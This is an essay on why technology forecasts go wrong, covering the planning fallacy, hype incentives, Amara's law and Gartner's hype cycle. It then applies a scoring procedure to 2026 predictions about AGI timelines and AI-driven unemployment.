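People seldom allow for things going wrong when they plan. *Planning Fallacy*, an essay on why projects overrun, describes research in which people asked for a "realistic" scenario imagined everything going to plan, just as they did when asked for their best case. The essay's remedy is to ignore the details of the plan and look at how long similar projects took.

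When any one of several routes would be enough, success is more likely than any single route suggests. If there are five independent ways to reach a goal and each has a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Someone who rejects each route as unlikely will conclude that the goal is out of reach. This may help explain why forecasters underestimated AI's scores on the MATH benchmark. Minerva's developers needed only one combination of methods that worked, whereas a robotaxi company needs its cars, maps, remote staff and permits all at once.

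### Definitions and figures that drift

A prediction is easier to defend if its meaning can change after the event. Both sides have changed what they mean by "driverless", as Brooks's record and his arguments with his critics show. The predicted date can also change. Luu notes that Kurzweil kept postponing a forecast about life expectancy. In 2001 he expected it to come true by 2011, and in 2016 he expected it by 2029.

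The names of technologies also change. Funk complained that leading technology magazines forecast essentially the same technologies each year under different names. This makes the record hard to check, because forecasts made under the old names get forgotten. Brooks describes researchers and companies who relabel their existing work to match the latest fashion and say they have been doing it all along.

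Forecasts get distorted when people copy them from one another. For example, Ng's forecast about speech and images became a claim about voice alone. Each shortened version was easier to put on a slide, and few writers checked the original.

### Who gains from a bold forecast

Bold forecasts can bring in money. Lashinsky (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, recalls that during the 1990s internet boom a company could raise its share price just by adding "dotcom" to its name. In 2001 the US National Science Foundation forecast a nanotechnology market worth $1 trillion by 2015. According to Funk, that forecast helped justify more than $20 billion of government support. He put the market for the two most-hyped materials, graphene and carbon nanotubes, at far less than $5 billion in 2019. The comparison exaggerates the error because nanotechnology covers much more than these two materials, but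 the rest would have had to supply nearly all of the trillion dollars.

In a study cited by Shi and Herniman, Alkemade and Suurs examined several thousand public statements about biofuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008. They suggest that in a technology's earliest phases, people base decisions more on expected than current performance, because few measures of current performance exist. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a paper on claims about AI that could match general human abilities, argues that hype makes ventures look legitimate by playing up benefits and playing down limitations. A forecast can also help make itself true if the money it attracts pays for the missing engineering.

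Investors can bias public predictions towards early dates even if everyone is honest. Suppose ten founders with similar plans expect to need 4, 5, 6 and so on up to 13 years, an average of 8.5. If investors back the three with the shortest estimates, those three expect to need five years on average. They can afford to present at conferences, and the others can't, so the public mostly hears the short estimates.

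Besides founders, Funk lists other groups with an interest: consultants who persuade clients that their methods are out of date, university press offices that imply a product is close, and websites that depend on page views. The number of consultants in professional and business services has grown fivefold since 1970. The number of university entrepreneurship programmes has grown from about 16 to more than 2,000.

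Research firms sell forecasts directly. Gartner charged $7,500 for the detailed version of its yearly chart of emerging technologies, and one of its analysts told WHYY's *Believe the hype* that most buyers were entrepreneurs, large companies and perhaps hedge funds. Vendors use this research too. A copy of Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence, 2024* carries a banner for VMware's AI product, although Gartner warns in the report that generative AI had mostly not yet delivered the business value people expected.

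This evidence establishes a motive, but not how much it distorts forecasts. Jupiter and Forrester both sold forecasts of online shopping. For 2003, Jupiter's forecast was nearly right and Forrester's was too high. In 1995, both firms' forecasts were too low. IDC's forecast of smartphone sales was also too low, and so were the 2022 tournament's forecasts of AI progress, though the tournament's forecasters had no product to sell. Commercial interests seem to predict the direction of an error best when the forecaster's own company makes the product or competes with it. For example, Gates overestimated tablets running Microsoft's software, and Ballmer underestimated a rival's phone.

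### Does Amara's law hold?

Many people in technology summarise these errors with Amara's law, which holds that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. It is named after Roy Amara, who was president of the Institute for the Future, a think tank. Futility Closet's *Amara’s Law* (2026) dates the saying to 1978, but Ridley, in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, writes that nobody is sure when or where Amara said it, and that colleagues remember it from the 1960s or 1970s.

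In a 1965 book, the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider called a version of the idea "a modern maxim", which suggests that it was already in circulation. Bill Gates wrote another version in the 1996 edition of *The Road Ahead*, according to the quotation collection WIST (2023). Like Ng's forecast, the saying has drifted from its source.

The versions also differ on how long the short run is. Licklider contrasted one year with five or ten, and Gates contrasted two years with ten. Amara gave no numbers. If Licklider was right, five-year predictions should mostly be too low, but nearly twice as many in the table above were too high as too low. If the short run includes five years, the saying fits better, but only for some technologies.

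| Technology | Earlier date | Later date | Does the saying fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet users | Negroponte too high for 2000 | Krugman too low for 2005 | Yes |
| Chatbots | Gartner too high for 2020 | Kokotajlo too low for 2026 | Yes |
| Robotaxis | Executives too early for 2020 | Brooks about eight years too cautious for 2032, if remote helpers are acceptable | Yes, on that definition |
| Headsets | IDC too high for 2020 | Goldman Sachs too high for 2025 | Short run only |
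| Voice search | Ng too high for 2019 | No sign yet of half of all searches | Short run only, so far |
| Radiologists' jobs | Hinton wrong for 2021 | Still wrong in 2026 | Short run only, so far |
| Online shopping | Forrester and Jupiter too low for 1998 | Forrester too high for 2003 | No, the errors came in the opposite order |
| Smartphones | IDC too low for 2015 | No later forecast scored | No |
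| AI benchmarks | Mostly too low one to three years ahead | No later forecast scored | No |

In all three cases that fit, enthusiasts' predictions were too early and those of sceptics or more cautious forecasters were too low, so the cases don't show that the same people make both mistakes. There is some evidence of such a bias in much smaller tasks. The British Psychological Society describes experiments at the University of Oslo in which people expected to be less productive over a long period than over a short one. But the tasks were things like reading a few pages, and reading speed is a poor model for the spread of a technology.

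Greenstein explains the saying with two processes. Friction delays a technology at first. Later, many firms and users experiment separately, and their discoveries add up to something nobody could have designed. In his example of digital music, the MP3 format solved the technical problem of sending songs over a network, but there were no licences or ways to pay. Over the next two decades companies supplied both, and streaming changed how people find and buy music.

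Friction may also explain some of the exceptions. People could start using ChatGPT without a purchasing department or any training, so there was little to delay it. A benchmark score doesn't depend on customers. The short-run claim is more likely to hold where adoption requires a new device, a change of routine or a legal settlement. The long-run claim is weaker, because some technologies never overcome the friction.

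### The hype cycle

Gartner's hype cycle chart adds a recovery after the short-run disappointment. A technology starts with a trigger, rises to a "peak of inflated expectations", falls into a "trough of disillusionment" and then climbs a "slope of enlightenment" to a "plateau of productivity". *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) presented the charts as a scorecard for separating hype from reality and a guide to when companies should adopt a technology.

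David Gerard, a critic of cryptocurrencies, traces Gartner's hype cycle chart to a 1992 magazine article by Howard Fosdick, who observed that publicity for a technology peaks well before the technology is useful to a company's computer department. Fosdick wanted to help readers tell which technologies would fail. Gartner's Jackie Fenn adapted his graph in 1995, and in her version the technology recovers. Gartner later added a label for technologies that become obsolete before they reach the plateau.

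Venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed the yearly hype cycle charts in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Machine Learning Times, 2016). He noted that the first chart showed speech recognition as nearly mature, though it took decades longer to mature. Another entry, emergent computing, disappeared from public view. According to TechRecipe, only a few of the more than 200 technologies on the charts went through the stages as drawn. Smartphones first appeared in 2006, already past the peak. A summary in *Worth Reading* (2020) adds that the charts missed major technologies even as they were becoming mainstream.

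Mullany's firm, Icon Ventures, said Gartner's predictions had held up "Not that well". He concluded that the typical technology doesn't follow the hype cycle, and that people think it does because they remember the technologies that survived and unconsciously remember past forecasts as better than they were.

Academic studies are mostly sceptical too. *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) reported that researchers had had little success confirming the hype cycle by experiment. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for it in Gartner's technology databases and found inconsistencies. *The Economist* estimated in 2024 that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover.

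By contrast, *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites a 2020 study by Kaivo-Oja of 151 technologies, most of which passed through all five stages. Researchers may disagree partly because they measure different things. Shi and Herniman note that studies have used patents, media coverage and web searches as signs of expectation. Showing that news coverage rose and fell is easier than showing that a technology later became useful.

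Gartner's individual dates can still be good. Analytics India Magazine reports that in 2016 Gartner estimated driverless cars were more than ten years from mainstream use, up from its earlier estimate of five to ten. That was a better forecast than the executives'. But a technology's place on the curve is a weak predictor of what will happen next. Gartner put generative AI past the peak of the curve in 2024, yet ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 200 million that August to 1.2 billion in September 2026.

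### Are failures just easier to remember?

People remember failed predictions better than successful ones, and this is the strongest objection to any pattern in this record. Few people quote Jupiter's forecast of online shopping, which was about right, while the forecast that half of searches would be by voice still appears in lists of statistics. If people mostly remember dramatic overestimates, the totals would show a bias towards optimism even if forecasters had none.

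The table has 15 predictions that were too high and 8 that were too low, but this is weak evidence that people are generally too optimistic about technology. The totals would look much the same if forecasters made both errors equally often and writers were 1.9 times as likely to keep quoting the overestimates. Fye and colleagues, who did not choose forecasts by fame, found that events were as likely to happen earlier than forecast as later, though they could count only events that had happened.

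Memory can also make sceptics look worse. Stoll's article and Krugman's remark about the fax machine are famous because they were embarrassing. Nobody knows the net effect of these influences.

The objection is much weaker against findings from questions chosen in advance. The organisers of the 2022 tournament chose their questions before anyone knew the answers, so selective memory can't explain why the forecasters underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in climate technology. The arithmetic of the S-curve doesn't depend on memory either, but it shows only how such errors can arise, not how often they do.

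The objection is most serious for the adoption forecasts, which make up 19 of the 30 predictions. Testing it would require collecting every forecast that a few research firms sold in a given year, including the ones nobody quotes. Fye, Mullins and Albright did not do this, so it is unclear from the record whether IDC's headset forecasts were typical of its work or among its worst.

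## How much weight should today's AI predictions get?

The best-known AI predictions of late 2026 are about office jobs and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that can do whatever a human mind can. Most are not due for years, and forecasters define AGI in different ways.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Date | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, November 2026 | 65% chance of AI that can do the mental tasks most people can do | Before 2028 | Capability |
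| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | AI with the full range of human mental abilities | October 2028 to October 2029 | Capability |
| Median expert, spring 2026 | AI on sale that beats top professionals in every desk job | 2050, if it comes this century | Capability and availability |
| Median superforecaster, spring 2026 | The same | 2047, if it comes this century | Capability and availability |
| Dario Amodei, May 2025 | Half of entry-level office jobs gone, unemployment of 10% to 20% | May 2026 to May 2030 | Consequence |
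| Rodney Brooks, for 2026 to 2035 | Robot hands stay far worse than human hands | Until 2036 | Capability |

Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, calls his milestone "minimal AGI". According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, his "full AGI" would also cover exceptional achievements, such as new scientific theories, and would follow three to six years later. The 65% is a provisional figure that Digg reported in November. In *No Virginia AGI is not imminent*, Marcus accused Legg of moving the goalposts by defining AGI as beating typical people, because the two had publicly discussed a more demanding definition a year earlier.

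Hassabis sets a higher standard with his proposed "Einstein Test", in which developers would train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. The same article reports that in January 2025 Anthropic's head, Amodei, predicted that AI would surpass nearly everyone at nearly everything within two to three years. That prediction falls due between January 2027 and January 2028.

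The experts and superforecasters answered a much stricter question. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. AGI counts as having arrived when more than half the panel agrees that such a system exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it does, a 25% chance of happening by 2039. Multiplying the two gives about a 20% chance by 2039, and the same method gives about 40% by 2050.

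Legg and the panel could therefore both be right. In 2027, a system might match most people at most mental tasks but still be worse than a good tax lawyer, or too expensive. *A Definition of AGI (2025)* proposes a common score, from 0% to 100%, based on the tests psychologists use to measure human abilities, with a well-educated adult as the standard. A forecaster could then give a score as well as a date.

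Brooks's predictions, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026* (Brooks, 2026), have a ten-year horizon and concern whether things will happen rather than when:

- Successful quantum computers will imitate physical systems directly instead of running general calculations.
- Only Waymo and Zoox will determine whether self-driving cars succeed in the United States.
- Humanoid robots' hands will remain "pathetic compared to human hands", and walking humanoids will be too unsafe near people without new kinds of mechanical systems.
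- Researchers will have several candidates to succeed today's neural networks, but no clear winner.
- Companies will surround language models with "lots of mechanism" to keep them boxed in.

The second prediction is about adoption, the last is about what products will look like, and the other three are mostly about capability. Brooks will again score the predictions himself, and "pathetic" and "lots of mechanism" leave him a lot of room for judgment. His prediction about hands, like his "no earlier than" predictions of 2018, can fail only if something happens too soon, and a single dexterous robot before 2036 would be enough to prove it wrong.

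### A procedure for reading a prediction

1. Restate the prediction so that two people who disagree about AI would score it the same way. Add a threshold, a place and a date where the forecaster gave none.
2. Identify the kind of claim. If the sentence contains several, score them separately.
3. Find the base rate. For technology forecasts one to five years ahead, the best available figure is the 38% that Fye and colleagues found.
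4. Look for a measured trend, and work out where it would lead by the date at its present speed and at half that speed.
5. Check how the speaker's earlier predictions turned out, and what the speaker gains from this one.
6. Name an early sign, something that should happen well before the date if the prediction is right and probably won't if it is wrong.

The details of a prediction often change what it means. In early 2026 the median superforecaster expected that by 2028 AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that the human score dates from 2024 and that many questions are about weather, sport and finance, where AI has better access to data. It adds that organisers test several systems every two weeks, so one may eventually pass by luck. Many who gave an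 early date thought the win would mean little. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a reason to play the milestone down, but anyone can check these details against the rules of the test.

### A capability claim: AGI by October 2029

Hassabis's definition has no pass mark, but Legg has proposed a test that has one. A system passes if it can do all typical human mental tasks and teams with full access to it can't find a weak point after months of searching. Restated using this test, the claim is that some system will pass by the end of October 2029. The system would have to exist by about the spring of that year to leave time for the search. Legg's test is an easier target than the Einstein Test.

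This prediction is only about capability, since it could come true without anyone buying or using the system. The 38% base rate is a starting point, but it comes from forecasts of much narrower things.

The longest-running measure, METR's time horizon, stood at up to 27 hours in November 2026. If it kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach about 24,000 hours by October 2029, or 12 years of one person's work. At half that speed, it would reach about 800 hours, or 20 working weeks. Either would be remarkable, but METR measures mostly software tasks, in which AI is especially strong, and Legg's test depends on a system's weakest ability.

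No comparable trend exists for the weaker abilities. Suppose three of them remain to be solved: learning a new job over months, understanding physical space as people do, and exercising judgement where no answer can be checked. If each independently has a 70% chance of being solved in time, the chance of solving all three is 34%. At 85% each, it is 61%. One advance could solve several at once, which would raise these figures, while a months-long search for weak points would lower them.

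Hassabis runs an AI laboratory and Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that raised $2.1 billion in May 2026, so he benefits when people expect rapid progress. His January 2025 prediction about a Millennium Prize problem was off by only about two months, although another company solved the problem. Legg has been consistent for longer. At the end of 2011 he gave 2025 as the most likely year for human-level AI and 2028 as the average of his distribution. He also expected an impressive "proto-AGI" with basic vision, hearing, movement and language within eight years, but no single system had all of these by the end of 2019.

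*从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (澎湃新闻, 2026) reports that in June Hassabis expected AGI in three to five years, give or take one. The later end of the three-to-five-year range was mid-2031. By October, he had moved it about 20 months earlier, to October 2029. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said. A forecaster who expects to keep moving a date in the same direction should make the whole change at once, so either he privately expected AGI sooner than he had said, or recent news was swaying him.

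Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). He found that company leaders' forecasts were slightly too early, and that things they expected in six months typically took six to 18. Multiplying Hassabis's two to three years by the same factor of one to three gives a range from late 2028 to late 2035.

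A reasonable estimate of the probability is 30% to 60% for the restated claim and 5% to 20% by the same date for the panel's stricter definition. The panel's figures imply less than 20%, but its members have underestimated the speed of AI progress before. Their median expert expected AI to solve 75% of the FrontierMath problems by 2030, and according to Todd it had solved 94% by September 2026.

The time horizon at 80% success was 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026. If the trend continues, it would reach about 140 hours by the end of 2027, or about 21 hours at half the speed. A result below 20 hours on comparable tasks then would count heavily against the October 2029 prediction. For the weaker abilities, the early sign to watch is how long testers need to find something that most people can do and the best model can't.

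### A jobs claim: 10% unemployment by May 2030

In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Amodei said AI "could" wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The unemployment claim is easy to restate as a forecast that the official US rate will reach at least 10% in some month by the end of May 2030, mainly because of AI. The claim about entry-level jobs needs a definition of those jobs, which Amodei didn't give. Both are consequence claims.

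Since 1948 the US unemployment rate has reached 10% in three periods: 1982–83, 2009 and 2020. At that frequency, the chance of another in the remaining three and a half years is about one in eight. The causes were high interest rates, a banking crisis and a pandemic, not technology.

Unemployment fell from 4.2% in June 2026 to 4.0% in November, but this is less reassuring than it looks because people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that the economy lost 6,000 jobs that month and that the labour force had shrunk by a million in a year. Counting that million as unemployed would raise the rate to only about 4.6%, and much of the labour force decline has other causes. Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) quotes the economist Dean Baker as saying that net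 immigration is near zero.

The US labour force has about 170 million people, so an unemployment rate of 10% would require roughly 10 million more unemployed. To reach that by May 2030, unemployment would have to rise by about 240,000 people a month. So far in 2026, the economy has gained an average of 71,000 jobs a month.

*Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Peter McCrory, who holds that post, found that unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude than among other workers. McCrory doesn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably by mid-2027, but he sees weaker hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI.

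The evidence on young workers is mixed. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study that found a 13% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations. A Danish study found a similar fall, but the fall was not strongly linked to whether firms had adopted AI. At the 15 largest technology companies, people with up to a year's experience made up 15% of new hires in 2023 and about 7% in late 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Amodei described a similar halving, but in the number of entry-level jobs, not in the share of one industry's new hires. Some of the institute's panellists blamed the wider economy.

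Amodei's account of how AI will affect jobs has changed several times. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he argued that when AI does 90% of a job, people do the other 10% and become ten times as productive. In June he said that lasting job losses might be built into the technology. He has a commercial interest in warning that AI can replace office workers, because the warning also advertises AI to their employers. But he also proposed a tax on AI companies' revenue, which he said was against his economic interest.

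Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will be able to do most entry-level office work by 2029, and a 5% to 20% chance that firms would then cut jobs fast enough to push unemployment to 10% by May 2030. The chance of both is 2.5% to 10%. Adding the one-in-eight chance of an ordinary crisis gives about a 15% to 20% chance that unemployment reaches 10%. Most of that chance comes from an ordinary crisis, not AI, so a rate of 10% would not by itself show that Amodei was right.

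Two other sources suggest that even these figures are not too low. In September 2026, Anthropic's economists published three scenarios for 2030, without giving any of them a probability. Unemployment reaches 11.9% only in the most extreme one, in which AI improves itself. Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, who expected AI to eliminate about 10 million jobs by 2050 if it progresses rapidly. Amodei's low figure would require about as many job losses within four years.

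The best early sign that Amodei is right would be a growing gap between unemployment among AI-exposed workers and among others, because a recession would usually raise both. A gap of two percentage points by the end of 2027 would be strong evidence. Anthropic's economists think the next year or two could reveal which path the economy is on, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

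### Will AI spread like earlier technologies?

The jobs estimate depends on how quickly firms change their staffing after AI becomes able to do the work. The base rates come from headsets, cars and websites, and AI may spread differently.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the main case for expecting a slow spread in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they don't mean unimportant, since they count electricity as normal. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

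1. Inventing a method, turning it into products, getting people to use them and reorganising work around them are separate stages.
2. The first stage can move very fast, but the last is limited by how quickly people and institutions change.
3. Where mistakes are costly, as in medicine, safety requirements slow the spread further.
4. Economic effects depend mostly on the last stage and will therefore take decades.

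Electric motors brought large gains to factories only after owners had redesigned buildings and working methods around them, which took about 40 years.

Current evidence fits the first two steps. *Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers found people using AI for only a fraction of what it can do. Karger and colleagues asked economists to assume rapid AI progress, and the economists forecast growth of only 3.5% a year.

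**Software reaches people through devices they already own.** Critics of the comparison with factories say it fails because a chatbot needs no new building, and ChatGPT passed a billion weekly users in under four years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that trying a product is different from relying on it. Todd's figures support both sides. AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, a small share but more than the 4% most forecasters had expected. Todd forecast 12% by 2027. If the share kept growing at that pace, it would pass half in late 2031, though S-curves usually slow down before then. Anthropic's middle scenario has AI *performing* half of all knowledge work by 2030, according to Open Magazine's *AI Could Boost US Economy but Squeeze Jobs and Wages, Anthropic Warns*. That is sooner, and performing a task is harder than assisting with it.

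**Revenue has beaten forecasts.** Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that they passed $100 billion in July. Even AI 2027, one of the most aggressive scenarios, put the largest company's revenue at $38 billion in September, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. People and firms don't spend this much on a novelty, which separates AI from headsets. However, $100 billion is only about 0.3% of US output, and many of the customers are abroad. Fast growth from a small base also misled Forrester in 2000, though that objection weakens each year the growth continues.

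AI now speeds up its own research, which earlier technologies such as the electric motor could not do. If AI does more of the work of improving AI, past trends may underestimate future progress. Karger and colleagues cite models in which automating both production and research makes economic growth accelerate without limit, and McCrory accepts that standard economics allows for this. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that AI speeds up research, while the delay is in adoption. For example, a hospital still needs approval for software, however quickly AI wrote it.

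The best counterargument is that a capable enough AI could do much of the adoption work too. It could connect itself to a company's old systems, check compatibility and train the staff. That would remove much of the friction Greenstein describes, but not the rules about who is liable or who must sign. How much of the delay comes from those rules will probably differ by industry. Software firms, which need little permission, should change first, and hospitals much later.

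The old record therefore seems a poor guide to how soon people start using AI, but a much better guide to how soon employers reorganise. No evidence yet contradicts it on reorganisation, but the figures cover only the four years since ChatGPT, and systems that can work alone for a day are much newer.

### Two ways to misuse the record

The failed forecasts for headsets, voice shopping and chatbots are poor grounds for dismissing claims about what AI will be able to do, because they were wrong mostly about what people wanted to buy or do. IDC's forecast was 19 times too high because few people wanted a headset, which has no bearing on whether a model can prove a theorem. In a December 2024 survey, AI researchers' median date for AI solving an open mathematical problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054, according to Todd. Anyone who expected a later date because technology forecasts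 are usually too optimistic would have been even further off than the researchers.

The opposite error is to trust people's predictions about jobs because they were right about AI's capabilities. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they expected different effects from highly capable AI, and much less because they disagreed about how fast AI would progress. Being right about progress therefore resolves only the smaller part of the disagreement. If AI proved able to do entry-level office work, the first probability in the estimate above would rise from 50% to 100%, but the chance of 10% unemployment caused by AI would only double, to between 5% and 20%. Hinton's prediction about radiologists failed at the second step, from AI's capabilities to their effect on jobs.

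Automation can also reduce employment. If AI does 90% of every job in a firm and the staff do the rest, the firm keeps everyone only if customers want about ten times as much of its product. A 60% rise in scans was enough to keep radiologists busy, but few firms could sell ten times as much. Low unemployment in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about employment at a time when AI can do most of the work.
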